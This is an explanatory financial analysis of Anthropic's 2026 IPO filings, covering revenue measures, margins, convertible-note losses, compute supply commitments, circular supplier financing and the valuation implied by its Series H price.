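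American rules require auditors to examine the annual statements in an S-1. The audited figures therefore include those listed in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026): revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, and net losses of $8.3 billion in 2024 and $41.9 billion in 2025. Rijo notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that the 2026 figures are unaudited. These include the quarter in which investors agreed the May price. They still deserve more trust than a leak, because investors can sue a company over false statements in a registration document. The audited statements don't cover run-rate revenue, customer counts or retention rates, which are Anthropic's own measures.

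### Run-rate revenue against booked revenue

Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, according to Rolfes's PitchBook research note *Anthropic* (2026). The S-1 defines run rate as usage fees from the previous 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to National Law Review (2026).

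A run rate of $47 billion a year is $3.92 billion a month. Anthropic later reported second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, an average of $3.85 billion a month, which is less than 2% lower.

The timing makes this a fair comparison. If Anthropic used the same definition in May, the figure came mostly from 28 days centred on the middle of the month, which was also the middle of the quarter. Sales were rising so fast that a run rate from the end of June would have been well above the quarter's average, even if both figures were accurate.

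The table shows all three quarters. Its figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, except for the first two net losses, which come from Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). The first-quarter operating loss and the computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from half-year totals and ratios in the filings.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
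|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Revenue multiplied by four | $18.9 billion | $46.2 billion | $67.8 billion |
| Computing cost | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $1.67 billion loss | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |
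| Net loss | $14.4 billion | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

The other two quarters also fit the run rates. First-quarter revenue was equivalent to $18.9 billion a year, between the run rates of $14 billion in February and $30 billion in April. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, between run rates of $65 billion in July and about $71 billion at the end of September. The July figure is Sacra's estimate. The September figure follows from The Korea Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation* (2026), which reported a run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion from 30 September.

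Anthropic was on course to book more revenue in 2026 than its May run rate implied. Rolfes had expected $35 billion to $44 billion for the year, less than the run rate, but the company booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, the year's total would be $50.2 billion.

Anthropic's older projections were less accurate. In late 2025 it projected revenue of $15.2 billion for all of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), but it passed that figure in the first half of the year.

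### The projections leaked in May

Anthropic told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports a forecast operating profit of $559 million, which would be Anthropic's first in any quarter. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments.

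The filed results were better. Revenue was $11.56 billion, 6% above the projection, and operating profit was $974 million, 74% above it.

The gap between projected and actual profit was probably wider than it appears. According to Rolfes, the projected $559 million left out stock-based compensation, the cost of paying employees in shares. The $974 million includes that cost. Excluding share pay and non-cash donations, adjusted operating profit for the second quarter was $2.2 billion, about four times the projection, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Rolfes had warned that share pay might turn the projected profit into a loss under standard accounting rules, but Anthropic still made a profit after counting it.

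The revenue forecast was easy to get roughly right because about half the quarter had passed when it leaked. Still, its accuracy rules out the suspicion that Anthropic sold the May round on an inflated forecast for that quarter.

### Gross and net revenue

Almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose customers can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment, including the fee, as revenue. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

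Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $16. Under gross accounting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. Under net accounting, it records $84 of revenue and no expense. It has $84 left either way, so the choice changes revenue and profit margins but not profit. The $16 fee is realistic for 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report, puts that year's sales through cloud marketplaces at $2.16 billion and the fees on them at about $351 million.

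Under accounting rules, how a seller records a sale depends on whether it is the "principal", which provides the service, or an "agent", which arranges for someone else to provide it. Anthropic argues that it is the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through partners such as Microsoft. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

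A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%. Subtracting $351 million from 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion lowers it by 7.7%, which is within that range.

The effect may have been larger by the time of the May deal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), a Bloomberg report, states that cloud platforms brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If the cloud companies received all of that increase, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar they brought in, more than twice the 2025 rate. Either their fees rose sharply or other partners received a large part of the money.

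The $2.7 billion was about 17% of first-half revenue, so 17% is a reasonable upper estimate of the correction. A correction of that size would reduce the May run rate from $47 billion to $39 billion, while a 6% correction would reduce it to $44 billion. When Axios compared the two companies in September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion. A 17% correction would lower Anthropic's figure to $54 billion, still above OpenAI's.

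### How much of each dollar Anthropic keeps

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product. For an AI company, that cost is mainly the computing needed to answer customers' requests. Investors had no official figure in May. Rolfes estimated a second-quarter margin of about 44% by assuming that all computing spending, projected at 56 cents per dollar of revenue, was a direct cost.

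The figures in the S-1 imply a far higher gross margin. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.29 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.38 billion for the first half. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates a gross margin of about 85% from those figures. The margin was 12% a year earlier.

The reported margin differs from Rolfes's estimate mostly because the two define costs differently. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the half-year but counted only 27% of it as the cost of serving paying customers. Most of the rest went to training new models, research and the company's own use of Claude, which it books as research and development. By Rolfes's method, the second-quarter margin was about 52%, so his estimate was still somewhat low.

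Anthropic uses a single pool of computing for all these purposes, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it divides the cost. Every $1 billion of computing cost moved from research to serving customers would lower the first-half margin by about six percentage points. The 85% margin also excludes the cloud companies' fees, which Anthropic books under sales, marketing and partnerships. Subtracting that whole category lowers the margin to 66%.

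Anthropic is hard to compare with other software companies, which also book development as research but may then sell a finished product for years. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) cites a disclosure that models released in the six months to September brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic has to replace its models that often to keep its customers, much of its research spending is effectively a running cost.

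To illustrate, OnlyCFO moves half of the research and development budget into the cost of revenue, which lowers the first-half margin to 55.5%. Moving the other half too would lower it by about another 30 percentage points, to about 26%. The right proportion depends on how much Anthropic could cut research before customers left for a rival's newer model, which can't be determined from accounting figures.

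The accounts show that Anthropic does not lose money when paying customers use Claude. Even if serving customers actually cost twice the reported amount, 71% of revenue would remain before partner fees.

### Who the customers are

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the 12 months to 30 September, up from just over 950 a year earlier. About 1,900 spent $1 million or more, and around 250 spent $10 million or more. Sacra reports that customers who spent at least $100,000 accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue over the 12 months. Some 40 million smaller customers made up the rest.

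Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. Rolfes had assumed 140%. This measure compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent earlier, so a group that once spent $1 million now spends about $9 million. Because the figure is a total for the group, a few customers whose spending grew sharply can raise it substantially, and a typical customer's spending may have grown much less.

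Anthropic depended less on its largest customers as its revenue grew. In 2025 two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue, according to Business Standard. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer provided more than 10%, and the top five provided about 25%. According to Sacra, the top five provided 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half if they were the same five companies.

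Rolfes was concerned that Amazon and Google, as investors in Anthropic, might account for 15% to 30% of its revenue. An investor's purchases are weaker evidence of demand than an unrelated customer's. The cloud companies buy Claude for their own use, but the 48% of revenue that came through cloud platforms does not show how much, because the buyers there are mostly outside businesses. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, so Amazon and Google together must have bought less than 20%, provided that Anthropic counts each as one customer. This rules out the upper part of Rolfes's range. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not name its five largest customers, so the concentration figures cannot narrow the range further.

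Few of these customers have promised to stay. Usage fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to less than 11 weeks of sales at the third-quarter pace. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, compares this with the company's computing contracts, many of which it must pay for even if customers leave.

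Anthropic could also lose revenue by enforcing its own rules more strictly. It estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months, Sacra reports. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### Why a rising valuation produced an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, nearly five times its revenue, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Other non-operating items accounted for about $7.7 billion more.

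Anthropic's accounts list these notes among its debts. If the holder can exchange a note for a fixed number of shares, the note's value rises with the share price. Anthropic must then record a larger debt and count the increase as a loss.

A $1,000 note that converts at $2.09 a share, the lower of the two conversion prices in Anthropic's November amendment, can become 478 shares. Those shares were worth about $12,400 at the Series G price of $25.91, adjusted for the September share split, and about $28,200 at the Series H price of $58.90. Anthropic's accounts would show the increase of about $15,800 as a loss, although no cash had left the company.

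Amazon's notes show the same effect on a much larger scale. They could convert into 1.84 billion shares, according to Bloomberg's report in Hindustan Times. The value of those shares rose by about $61 billion between the Series G and Series H prices, from $48 billion to $108 billion. Amazon's own valuations were slightly lower. They rose by almost $56 billion, from $42.2 billion after the Series G, as Fortune reported, to $97.9 billion in June. On either estimate, Amazon's notes account for most of Anthropic's charge.

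So the May deal caused much of the reported loss. If investors had paid the February price again, these notes would hardly have changed in value, and if the share price had fallen, Anthropic would have recorded a gain.

Anthropic's $72.4 billion charge in the first half of 2026 followed similar charges of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, although Muppidi and Hirsch describe it as a one-time charge. Together the charges total $113.1 billion. This agrees with The Tribune (2026), which attributes $113.2 billion of Anthropic's $132.9 billion accumulated deficit to such revaluations. Anthropic's other losses since 2021 therefore total a little under $20 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that further charges in the third quarter brought the nine-month total to $94.3 billion,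 out of a net loss of $104 billion. The charges on each note stop once it converts into shares.

The real cost of the notes is that the other shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. A fully diluted share count normally reflects that cost already, so an investor who used one and also marked Anthropic down for the revaluation loss would be subtracting the same cost twice.

Cash flow better shows whether the business was using up its investors' money. Operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half, according to Mowshowitz, and OnlyCFO calculates that $3.4 billion remained after spending on equipment and other long-lived assets. Some of this came indirectly from investors, because Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash, and American accounting rules normally count interest received as operating cash flow. Operating cash flow was positive even without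 the interest.

### The third quarter

Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second, and Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss. In the November amendment, it attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme.

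The $2 billion donation charge was enough on its own to turn an operating profit into a loss, although Rijo's headline attributes the loss to computing. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The operating result worsened by $1.54 billion, less than the charge. Adjusted operating profit, which excludes donations and share pay, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

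Short-term computing purchases reduced profitability. Adjusted profit fell from 19% of revenue to 15%, and computing costs rose from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The short-term purchases cost $5 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill. That is the full cost of the capacity, so the premium Anthropic paid over a long contract is unclear. Anthropic expected to use more of this capacity in the near term, so margins were likely to remain under pressure.

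Rolfes had said the third quarter would show whether the fall in computing costs relative to revenue would last. Computing cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, well below the first quarter's 72 cents but above the second quarter's unusually low figure.

The slower growth is harder to explain. Anthropic wrote that demand exceeded its available computing capacity, which would mean it could have sold more. But its computing costs grew by more than three-quarters in the quarter, while revenue grew by less than half. A shortage could explain that only if much of the new capacity went to research or cost far more per unit.

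Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that they lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and adding that back raises growth from 47% to 52%. Mowshowitz suggests that customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, that OpenAI's competing Astra model was impressive, and that usage may dip in summer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the more serious possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, was nearing saturation.

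October's figures are evidence against saturation. The run rate rose 14% in a month, from about $71 billion to $81 billion. At that pace it would grow about 48% over a quarter, the same rate as in the third quarter and about a third of the rate Anthropic was reporting when investors agreed to the $900 billion valuation.

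## What the contracts with suppliers show about the money

Anthropic did not say how it would divide the Series H money between safety research, computing and products, but its supply contracts suggest that most of it would go to computing. In the two months before the round closed, Anthropic signed up for as much as ten gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom. The industry measures a data centre by the electricity it can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Campbell and Pau of The Information reported that Broadcom was backing a $35 billion chip order to give Anthropic one gigawatt, and at that price the entire Series H would have bought chips for less than two gigawatts.

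### The agreements of spring 2026

In April Amazon agreed to supply up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and Amazon promised to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were met, according to Inter Capital. The S-1 later put the minimum spending at $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference.

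Google and Broadcom agreed to provide another five gigawatts, using tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips they develop together. Inter Capital puts Broadcom's part at about 3.5 gigawatts, arriving from 2027 to 2031. Anthropic rents TPU capacity from Google's cloud and leases TPU equipment through Broadcom, so it has separate obligations to the two companies.

The third agreement let Anthropic use SpaceX's Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, for a total of up to $45 billion. Either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. By October, further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the full capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that the right to cancel begins only when initial periods end in January and March 2027.

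Business Standard reports from a confidential draft of the S-1 that Anthropic's long-term commitments had passed $417 billion by early 2026, more than six times the amount it raised in May. The figures public in the spring added up to only about $145 billion, made up of $100 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for SpaceX.

### $895.4 billion of commitments

In its S-1 amendment of 2 November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, including nearly $70 billion within twelve months. Payments on the rest run to 2045. National Law Review notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed dollar amount.

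The press had reported smaller totals before then. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September, covered six partners, and other outlets calculated about $800 billion from the October filing. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that such totals are not interchangeable, because they mix minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from counting more kinds of contract.

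The table lists the largest contracts. The amounts and exit terms come from Tom's Hardware's analysis of the October filing, except for Google's minimum. Rijo reports that this minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the November amendment.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, starting from 2026 | Only after a default |
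| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only after missed targets or a serious breach |
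| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

Excluding the AMD contract, which has no fixed dollar amount, these contracts total about $644 billion. The other $250 billion or so must come from agreements that Anthropic signed later or did not describe in the October filing.

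Anthropic's data center commitments totalled $895.4 billion, almost 14 times what it raised in the Series H. But most of the payments were not due for years, because Anthropic pays for capacity as suppliers deliver it. On 30 September the company had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, according to *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, UA.News' summary of a Fortune report. That was about twice what it owed over the next twelve months.

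The commitments through 2030 are harder to cover. After spending the entire $146.6 billion, Anthropic would still need about $301 billion by the end of 2030, or $71 billion a year. Its run-rate revenue at the end of October was $81 billion. Without growth or new money, the commitments would take 87% of revenue, and the remaining 13% would not cover salaries and the cloud companies' sales fees. Anthropic therefore needed to grow, raise more money or do both, and the November listing was one way to raise it.

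### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends with the supplier. Suppose a cloud company bought $5 billion of Anthropic shares at the Series H price.

1. The cloud company pays $5 billion and receives about 8.5 million shares. It has exchanged one asset for another, so its profit does not change.
2. Anthropic spends the $5 billion on the cloud company's servers over the following year. The cloud company records $5 billion of revenue. If the servers cost it $3 billion to provide, it also records a $2 billion profit.
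3. Other investors then buy Anthropic shares at a price 50% higher. The cloud company raises the value of its stake to $7.5 billion and records a gain of $2.5 billion.

The cloud company has now reported $5 billion of revenue and $4.5 billion of profit before tax, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for any computing. It has $3 billion less cash than it started with, because its original $5 billion came back and it spent $3 billion on the servers. In exchange, it holds shares that it has not sold.

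The arrangement inflates the supplier's revenue but not Anthropic's, which rises only when somebody buys Claude. It could, however, inflate Anthropic's valuation, because a supplier can afford to overpay for shares. In the example, the cloud company recovers $2 billion of its $5 billion through profit on the servers, so it breaks even if the shares are worth $3 billion. An ordinary fund paying the same price would lose $2 billion. This reasoning applies only to servers that Anthropic would not have rented from the supplier without the investment.

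Amazon's second-quarter gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic preferred shares was ten times what it invested in the Series H, because most of the gain came from shares it already owned.

### Suppliers among the Series H investors

Amazon supplied $5 billion of the hyperscalers' $15 billion, and Google probably supplied the other $10 billion. Fortune reported that Google had promised in April to provide $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more later. Microsoft may also have supplied part of the money, since it had committed $5 billion in late 2025.

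The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix invested undisclosed amounts. They do less direct business with Anthropic than Amazon does, because memory mostly reaches Anthropic inside equipment that other companies buy or build.

Some of the funds also had ties to suppliers. Blackstone invested in the Series H and, with the investment firm Apollo, was financing chips for Anthropic's use, so it stood to earn money from Anthropic as both a lender and a shareholder. D1 Capital, one of the co-leads, also owned part of SpaceX, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could raise the value of that holding, though D1 would get only a small part of the benefit.

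### The terms of the suppliers' money

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its S-1, including its financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out many of the commercial details, which American rules allow for information that is confidential and not material to investors.

Google may make $30 billion of its $40 billion commitment depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, among other details, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are demanding. Such a condition makes the money less circular, because Anthropic has to sell enough Claude before it can collect. But Google could also withhold the money just when weak sales made Anthropic need it.

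Amazon's funding depends instead on computing capacity. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages of $5 billion, according to NDTV Profit. Capefearadvisors notes that Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers capacity and expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. The credit would therefore become available at about the time Anthropic's bills from Amazon rose, which closely resembles the worked example.

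Reports differ on how much Amazon had invested by October. KSL puts it at at least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion to come. Hindustan Times puts it at about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come. Both add up to $33 billion, and the difference is probably a further $5 billion that Amazon had an option to invest.

Amazon is not allowed to own more than 12% of Anthropic, but Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian summary of a TechCrunch report, puts its stake after the listing at 14.7%. Both figures can be right if the cap applies to the fully diluted share count and the 14.7% to outstanding shares only. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its outstanding shares were worth $1.3 trillion and its fully diluted shares $1.8 trillion, so 14.7% of the first is 10.6% of the second. Sostav adds that Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes,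 which would exceed the cap on either count. The cap limits how much Amazon can gain as a shareholder, but it doesn't limit how much computing Amazon can sell.

Broadcom's agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, before the Series H talks began. It lets Anthropic use convertible notes to pay up to $42 billion in chip rent. Broadcom provides no cash, but when a quarterly payment falls due, it can receive a note from Anthropic for the amount. Interest is added to the debt at 9% a year, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

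If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the interest rate on new notes rises to 13%. At that rate, $1 billion would grow to $1.90 billion in five years. UA.News reports that the notes may then also convert into shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom would receive almost 18% more shares than at the full price, leaving the other shareholders with a smaller share of the company.

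Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom by issuing notes, which could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion lease for Broadcom's chips, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic did not expect to issue any of the notes before its listing. Certain defaults could make much of its rent due immediately and restrict its use of the notes to pay that rent.

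### The criticism

Critics argue that a small group of companies is creating demand for its own products, and that the resulting sales and share prices then justify more investment. The clearest case is Broadcom, which expects its revenue from AI chips to reach about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. Anthropic is likely to be its largest computing customer in 2027, and Broadcom is offering Anthropic credit to pay the rent. Investors who value Broadcom on those forecasts are partly relying on sales that Broadcom finances.

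Broadcom has also promised to protect other lenders against some losses. In October a group including Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that would buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would sell the equipment. If the sale raised less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom would pay the difference. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion. Its maximum liability is about $43 billion.

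The sale price could well be low. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them. Campbell and Pau had called Broadcom's earlier guarantee a bigger gamble than similar deals by Nvidia, which has more money to absorb a loss.

A fall in Anthropic's sales could therefore cause several losses at once. Google could withhold up to $30 billion, Broadcom's credit would become more expensive, and Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments. If Anthropic then defaulted on its leases, Broadcom would lose a major customer and have to pay the lenders. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School says that such guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the financial system.

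The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published a week after Anthropic's listing, raised the same concern about the whole industry. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

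Hyperscalers' total AI-related exposure had passed $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The Bank of England thought their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Some private lenders were already becoming more selective about data centre deals. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* notes that share prices had fallen in the preceding months, but that the damage to other markets had been limited.

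### Testing the criticism against the accounts

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its revenue comes from customers, not suppliers, and that most of the Series H came from investors who sell it nothing. The accounts for the first nine months of 2026 support the first claim. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in revenue and spent about $18.9 billion on computing.

Less than a fifth of that revenue came from Amazon and Google, so other customers paid at least $26.6 billion. That is well above Anthropic's entire computing bill.

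Anthropic had also kept most of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so over its whole history it had spent only about $10 billion more than its business brought in. By the autumn, nothing had happened at Anthropic on the scale of the worked example, in which the supplier's entire investment comes back as sales within a year.

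The claim about the Series H investors is probably right too. Investors other than the hyperscalers put in 68% to 77% of the round, depending on whether the $15 billion includes the old notes. The three memory companies would have had to invest more than $12 billion together to bring even the lower figure below 50%. The four firms that led the round and negotiated its price were investment funds, which had no computing to sell. A supplier's willingness to overpay therefore does not explain the $900 billion valuation.

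Anthropic's future commitments are a harder test because they far exceed anything it has paid so far. The table compares them with the maximum each supplier promised to invest or lend between late 2025 and the listing. It excludes shares that suppliers agreed to buy alongside the listing.

| Supplier | Funding promised | Anthropic's commitment | Funding as part of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $25 billion | $110 billion | 23% |
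| Google | $40 billion | $121.3 billion | 33% |
| Broadcom | $42 billion | $161.2 billion | 26% |
| Microsoft | $5 billion | $44.9 billion | 11% |
| AMD | $5 billion | $20 billion | 25% |
| All five | $117 billion | $457.4 billion | 26% |

Nvidia promised another $10 billion, although Anthropic mostly rents Nvidia chips from other companies. Even if every supplier, including Nvidia, paid the maximum, they would cover only 28% of the money Anthropic needs.

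Supplier money could matter much more in the early years. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The $77 billion total exceeds the nearly $70 billion due within twelve months of the November amendment, although the money from Broadcom's notes can be used only for Broadcom's leases. If Anthropic drew heavily on these facilities, its suppliers would temporarily finance a large part of their own sales.

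The criticism is therefore a weak account of Anthropic's revenue up to the listing, but a much stronger warning about what happens if growth stops. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. Its commitments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. To pay that much at the same ratio, it would need annual revenue of about $181 billion, more than twice its October run rate.

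## What valuation models said the price assumed

Investors who bought at a $900 billion valuation needed Anthropic to take in more than the $181 billion a year that would cover its computing, because they also expected a return. To estimate how much more, analysts either compared the price with current revenue or calculated how much future cash would justify it.

### Revenue multiples

When Anthropic began to weigh offers above $900 billion in late April, that valuation was 30 times its latest published run-rate revenue of $30 billion. By the time the round closed, the run rate had passed $47 billion, which lowered the multiple to about 19. The lead investors agreed to the price between those dates, at about 20 times run-rate revenue. They probably had newer sales figures than the public did, so they thought they were paying less than 30 times revenue.

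The table compares post-money valuations with run rates. All figures except those for the Series G come from the June 2026 note by PitchBook analyst Rolfes.

| Company | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Series G | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, Series H | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25 billion to $33 billion | 26 to 34 |
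| Databricks | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | 25 |
| xAI, within SpaceX | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78 |

By this measure Anthropic was cheaper than OpenAI and cheaper than it had been in February. Part of the gap with OpenAI exists because Anthropic reports revenue gross and OpenAI reports it net, as the technology analyst Evans (2026) pointed out when the round closed. A 17% correction for this, about the largest that the filed accounts support, would raise Anthropic's multiple to about 25, just below OpenAI's range.

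Anthropic looked even cheaper when compared with listed companies. Wang's Reuters article, *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, named Palantir, SpaceX and Cloudflare as reference points for the listing. In August they traded at 42 to 53 times their expected 2026 revenue. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was about 19 times its 2026 revenue, if fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's. But Palantir was one of the most expensive shares on Wall Street, and a different set of companies would have given a different result.

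A revenue multiple also leaves out how much of that revenue the company keeps. Suppose two companies each have $47 billion of revenue and a $965 billion valuation. If one keeps 35 cents of each dollar as cash, its buyers pay 59 times its yearly cash. If the other keeps 10 cents, they pay 205 times. Growth and customer retention matter even more. In 2025, Jamin Ball of Altimeter, which co-led Anthropic's round a year later, joked that AI start-ups had an "experimental run rate" because customers were trying many products without committing to any, according to Mint's *AI valuations are verging on the unhinged*.

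### Working backwards from the price

A discounted cash flow valuation adds up the cash a business is expected to produce, reducing each amount to account for delay and risk. If investors want a 12% annual return, $112 arriving next year is worth $100 today, and $100 arriving in four years is worth about $64. A reverse discounted cash flow valuation starts with the price and calculates how much cash the business would have to produce to justify it. Rolfes did this for Anthropic's $965 billion post-money valuation.

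He used a 12% cost of equity, the yearly return that shareholders require for bearing the risk, and 3% terminal growth, the rate at which free cash flow rises each year after 2030, for ever. Free cash flow is the money left after running costs, taxes and spending on equipment.

value of the business = yearly free cash flow ÷ (cost of equity − terminal growth)

A buyer who pays that value gets 9% of it in cash in the first year, while the business grows by 3%, and the two add up to the required 12%. Rolfes concluded that Anthropic would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. The upper figure works out like this:

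1. $135 billion divided by 0.09 is $1.5 trillion, the value of the business in 2030.
2. Money growing at 12% a year for four years multiplies by 1.574.
3. $1.5 trillion divided by 1.574 is $953 billion today.

Discounted over a full four years, the lower figure of $120 billion in cash flow supports a valuation of $847 billion, and a valuation of $965 billion requires $137 billion. Rolfes may have discounted only to the end of 2029, a little over three and a half years, in which case about $130 billion would be enough. Either way, $120 billion is too little, and he values that cash flow at no more than $875 billion in his base case.

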